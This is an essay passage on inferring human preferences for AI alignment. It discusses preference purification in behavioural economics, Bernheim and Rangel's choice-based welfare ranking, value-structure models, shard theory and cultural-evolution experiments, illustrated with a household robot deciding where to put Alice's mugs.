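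However, people usually adjust their rules in response to results. When experimenters changed which share-picking strategy paid best, some people switched, though others kept the old strategy. Unlike the robot, a person who would change a rule once it stopped serving a purpose has that purpose behind the rule, even if they never think about it.

People can also say what they want. One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that humans have additional structure for considering what they want, so they don't have to rely on what they do on autopilot. Another commenter replied by describing a robot that gives a long, thoughtful answer about its deepest wishes and then "goes right back to zapping blue". Alice's answer is therefore better evidence of what she wants if it can affect what she does, or at least what she would accept from somebody else.

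### Is there a rational person underneath?

Economists meet the same problem when people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among those who could choose between the mug and money. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, so at least one figure seems wrong, but the data don't show which.

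A popular response is *preference purification*, which means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want policymakers to steer people gently towards better decisions, describe the mistakes as choices people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Preference purification assumes that people have stable preferences behind their errors and that an outsider can tell the two apart. AI methods that infer a reward function from the actions of a biased planner make the same assumptions.

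Infante and colleagues object that purification models a person as an *inner rational agent* trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would reach its perfectly consistent preferences. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria, whichever is more prominently displayed. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Purification works only if SuperReasoner would choose the same food however the cake and fruit were displayed.

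Infante and colleagues see no reason why SuperReasoner would prefer the same food wherever it was placed. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no principle of reasoning by following Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. If rationality required him to rank the two, he could make up a ranking, but it would hardly count as something Joe had wanted all along.

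They also mention, in a footnote, a person who follows the rule of never exchanging anything. She keeps a mug if she starts with a mug, and a pen if she starts with a pen. No fixed ranking of mugs and pens fits both choices. No one can exploit her inconsistency through a series of bad trades, because she never trades. Her rule doesn't come from a preference between the objects, though she may still want to avoid the bother of trading.

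Some economists use a formula to purify preferences. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky options. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed fitting a model of how people distort probabilities to the patient's answers, then removing the distortion. Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The standard theory of rational choice rules out this combination. The formula treats these people as if they had exaggerated the difference between 99% and certainty, but they had just read the correct probabilities, so it is hard to say what they got wrong.

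The objection also applies to preference learning. A fitted bias describes how someone's choices depart from an optimal plan, but it doesn't show that she was trying to follow one. Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation as *regularisation*, tidying data to fit a model without claiming to find what the person really wants. For example, a model of unemployment may need one home address for each person, including people who have two homes or none.

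The statistician Leonard Savage's experience gives some support to purification. He first answered the two choices in the Allais paradox as most people do, then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. He saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, changed his second answer and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that a different line of thought might have led him to change his first answer instead.

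Their own argument is weakest where it moves from cases like Joe's to the claim that underlying preferences are not a useful concept for judging welfare. They accept that when energy companies sell an identical product, customers who pick an expensive tariff would rather pay less. But Joe would pay only a small premium for the more prominent food, so a robot that chose the wrong one for him would do little harm. The argument shows that some preferences are incomplete, but many others may still be definite.

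*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her real ones. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets them. If she intends to stay healthy and believes this means choosing fruit over cake, choosing fruit makes her more coherent. In *On the Econ within*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

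This defence works best if only one coherent version of a person is closest to the real one, and the paper treats ties, where several versions are equally close, as a serious problem. Suppose Alice wants to save steps and believes the new cupboard would save them, but still uses the old one. She could become coherent by switching cupboards or by no longer caring about the steps. Coherence alone doesn't favour the first change, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as regret.

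### Judging by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people without asking what lies beneath their choices. They distinguish the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of a situation that may affect what someone chooses but that a planner acting for her would ignore, such as the order in which options appear. They then define a relation P*:

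x P* y if she never chooses y when x is also available

One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions and other options. Suppose Alice can keep her mugs in a left-hand cupboard, in a right-hand cupboard or on a damp shelf. The ancillary condition is the side she looks from. She uses the cupboard on that side, and never uses the shelf while either cupboard is free. Both cupboards then rank above the shelf, but neither ranks above the other. A robot using this ranking would avoid the shelf and could use either cupboard.

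Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. Because the relation uses only choices, it applies equally to someone who optimises and someone who follows a heuristic. But it often leaves options unranked. For instance, a shopper may take strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but leave with nothing when there are thirty. Under P*, either the jam or nothing could then be best for her. Likewise, P* can't rank two savings rates if an employee keeps whichever is the default.

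It also requires a decision about which conditions to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which conditions would still matter if someone else made the choice. If the robot puts the mugs away, the dishwasher is still in the same place, so its position is part of what Alice gets. The order in which she would have opened the cupboards no longer matters, so that order is ancillary and can be ignored.

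The most doubtful premise is that consistent choices deserve respect because they are choices. If Alice always returns her mugs to the old cupboard out of habit, P* ranks that cupboard first, even if she would be delighted to find them somewhere else. Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to disregard choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. But to decide which choices to disregard, the planner needs to know what counts as a mistake, which is the question Bernheim and Rangel hoped to avoid.

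A robot that sees only one room can learn very little this way. If the mugs are in the old cupboard, the robot can infer that there is no other available place Alice would always choose over it. The robot can't infer that she would always choose the old cupboard over any particular alternative, because that depends on what she would do under conditions it hasn't seen.

### Reasons, values and shards

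Some AI researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A reward function loses this information because it reduces everything to one number. Suppose Alice keeps her grandmother's chipped mug at the front of the cupboard out of loyalty, although it gets in the way. A robot that has learned only the reward for keeping the mug there has no basis for deciding what to do when it breaks.

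Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these norms. A norm against moving people's things without asking would protect Alice's mugs whether or not she has a goal for them. The weakest premise in their argument is that agreed norms can settle enough cases, because a robot told to tidy up still has to decide where Alice would like things to go.

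A rule can also come first and produce a goal later. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence in *Constructive Alignment* that people often value an option more after choosing it. Alice may have picked the cupboard because it was nearest and come to like having her mugs there. Kanwal and Tran add that the way someone asks about a preference can shape it, so the robot's question might partly create the wish that Alice reports. These changes are most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so the evidence is much less convincing for strong preferences.

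De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure that a machine can use. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. This conclusion follows from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health, and requires no observations of the cousin near scorpions. In the proposed model, the value of an outcome o is

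V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself, and each Impact term is the difference she expects o to make to another outcome xᵢ that she cares about. Suppose Miriam would lose 100 points by catching flu and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 12 points to her, even if she values it not at all for itself. Ordinary IRL might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding and would have no way of inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

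The same structure implies that if the old cupboard was valuable to Alice only because it saved steps, it loses that value when the dishwasher moves. If she understands this and keeps using it, either she values it for some other reason or she isn't calculating. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies to support the claim that the mind computes expected values. But the weakest premise is that these calculations connect most of what people do and want, because the experiments on heuristics found many choices that people seemed to make without them. The scorpion is also an easy case, since nearly everyone would give the same answer. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because she thinks it is harmless.

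According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, there is no sharp line between a rule and a value. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. A baby who happens to reach for juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. As she learns to predict what will happen, the same influence can develop from a reflex into something like a goal, leading her to look for juice she can't see.

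On this view, a person's values needn't form one consistent ranking. One influence would act on the dieters who kept tempting food in the pantry when they unpacked the shopping, and another when they felt like a snack. The theory assumes that most of the cortex starts without built-in knowledge, that the brain learns by prediction, and that rewards strengthen whatever thoughts led to them. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because evolution may have built in more than simple reward signals. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't settle which influence a robot should serve when two conflict.

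*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that a preference is an interpretation made by human observers, not a fact about the person they observe. Observers find this interpretation natural because evolution has equipped them to understand each other that way. The argument builds on the proof that behaviour alone can't identify a goal. A commenter called Veedrac objected that it confuses a quantity with the scale used to measure it. Temperature scales are arbitrary, and one could even give hotter things lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, Alice may really like one cupboard better than another even though no particular reward function is the true one. This is a fair objection to the claim that preferences aren't real, but it doesn't give the robot a way to infer Alice's preferences from her behaviour.

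### Things that suit people although nobody arranged them

Someone may have built Alexander's robot to serve a goal. In one version of the story, the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. The robot follows its rule without having that goal itself. Similarly, an arrangement that suits people can have a cause other than the wishes of whoever maintains it.

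Some features of the environment suit people even though nobody arranged them, such as the oxygen in the air. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, pointed out early in the work on RLSP that evolution has fitted people to an environment they didn't arrange. An algorithm that looks only for the results of human effort might infer that people don't care what the air is made of, or even that they want more carbon dioxide in it, since they have been adding some.

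The oxygen isn't evidence of anybody's goal, and evolution has no wishes, but Alice does want to breathe. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as how someone would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so wanting to breathe counts. A machine could infer that Alice values breathing from her wish to stay alive and a knowledge of biology. It could learn from the state of the air only that her wish to breathe is currently satisfied.

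Customs are a harder case, because people maintain them deliberately without necessarily knowing why they work. An experiment in Lille, France, used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible designs. Students worked in 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. A student's pay depended on their own wheels and on the next student's.

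The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. But the students' understanding didn't improve. On a ten-question test about which of two wheels would roll faster, the average score was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. Each student could keep what worked and try small changes, so the wheels improved without anyone having to work out the physics.

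The final wheels reflect a goal, since all the students wanted speed and the experimenters paid them for it. But an observer would be wrong to infer a preference from the position of each weight, or to assume that the last student had planned the design. RLSP makes the second mistake, because it models Alice as knowing how her actions affect the world. The experiment therefore separates having a goal from understanding how to reach it, but it doesn't show that good designs can arise without a goal.

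People in a real household may also follow a rule without a goal behind it. Suppose people store food as their parents did, and families with safer methods stay healthier and have more imitators. Storage would then become safer over the generations, even if everyone cared only about following tradition when they stored food. An observer who inferred that the families stored food this way to prevent food poisoning would be wrong about their aim, even though the families would certainly not want to be poisoned.

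Asking people to explain a custom may not reveal what it does for them. In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This made no noticeable difference to how fast the wheels improved, and understanding barely changed. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the centre of mass lay. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 received one about the first factor only, 17 about the second only and 6 about both, while the other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students who learned about one factor understood it better, and the other factor less well, than students who had received no theory. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, which probably kept them from discovering what the theory left out.

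A family might tell a robot that they keep onions in a dark cupboard to save space on the worktop. If the robot moved the onions to a bright shelf, the worktop would stay clear, as the family said they wanted, but the onions would sprout sooner.
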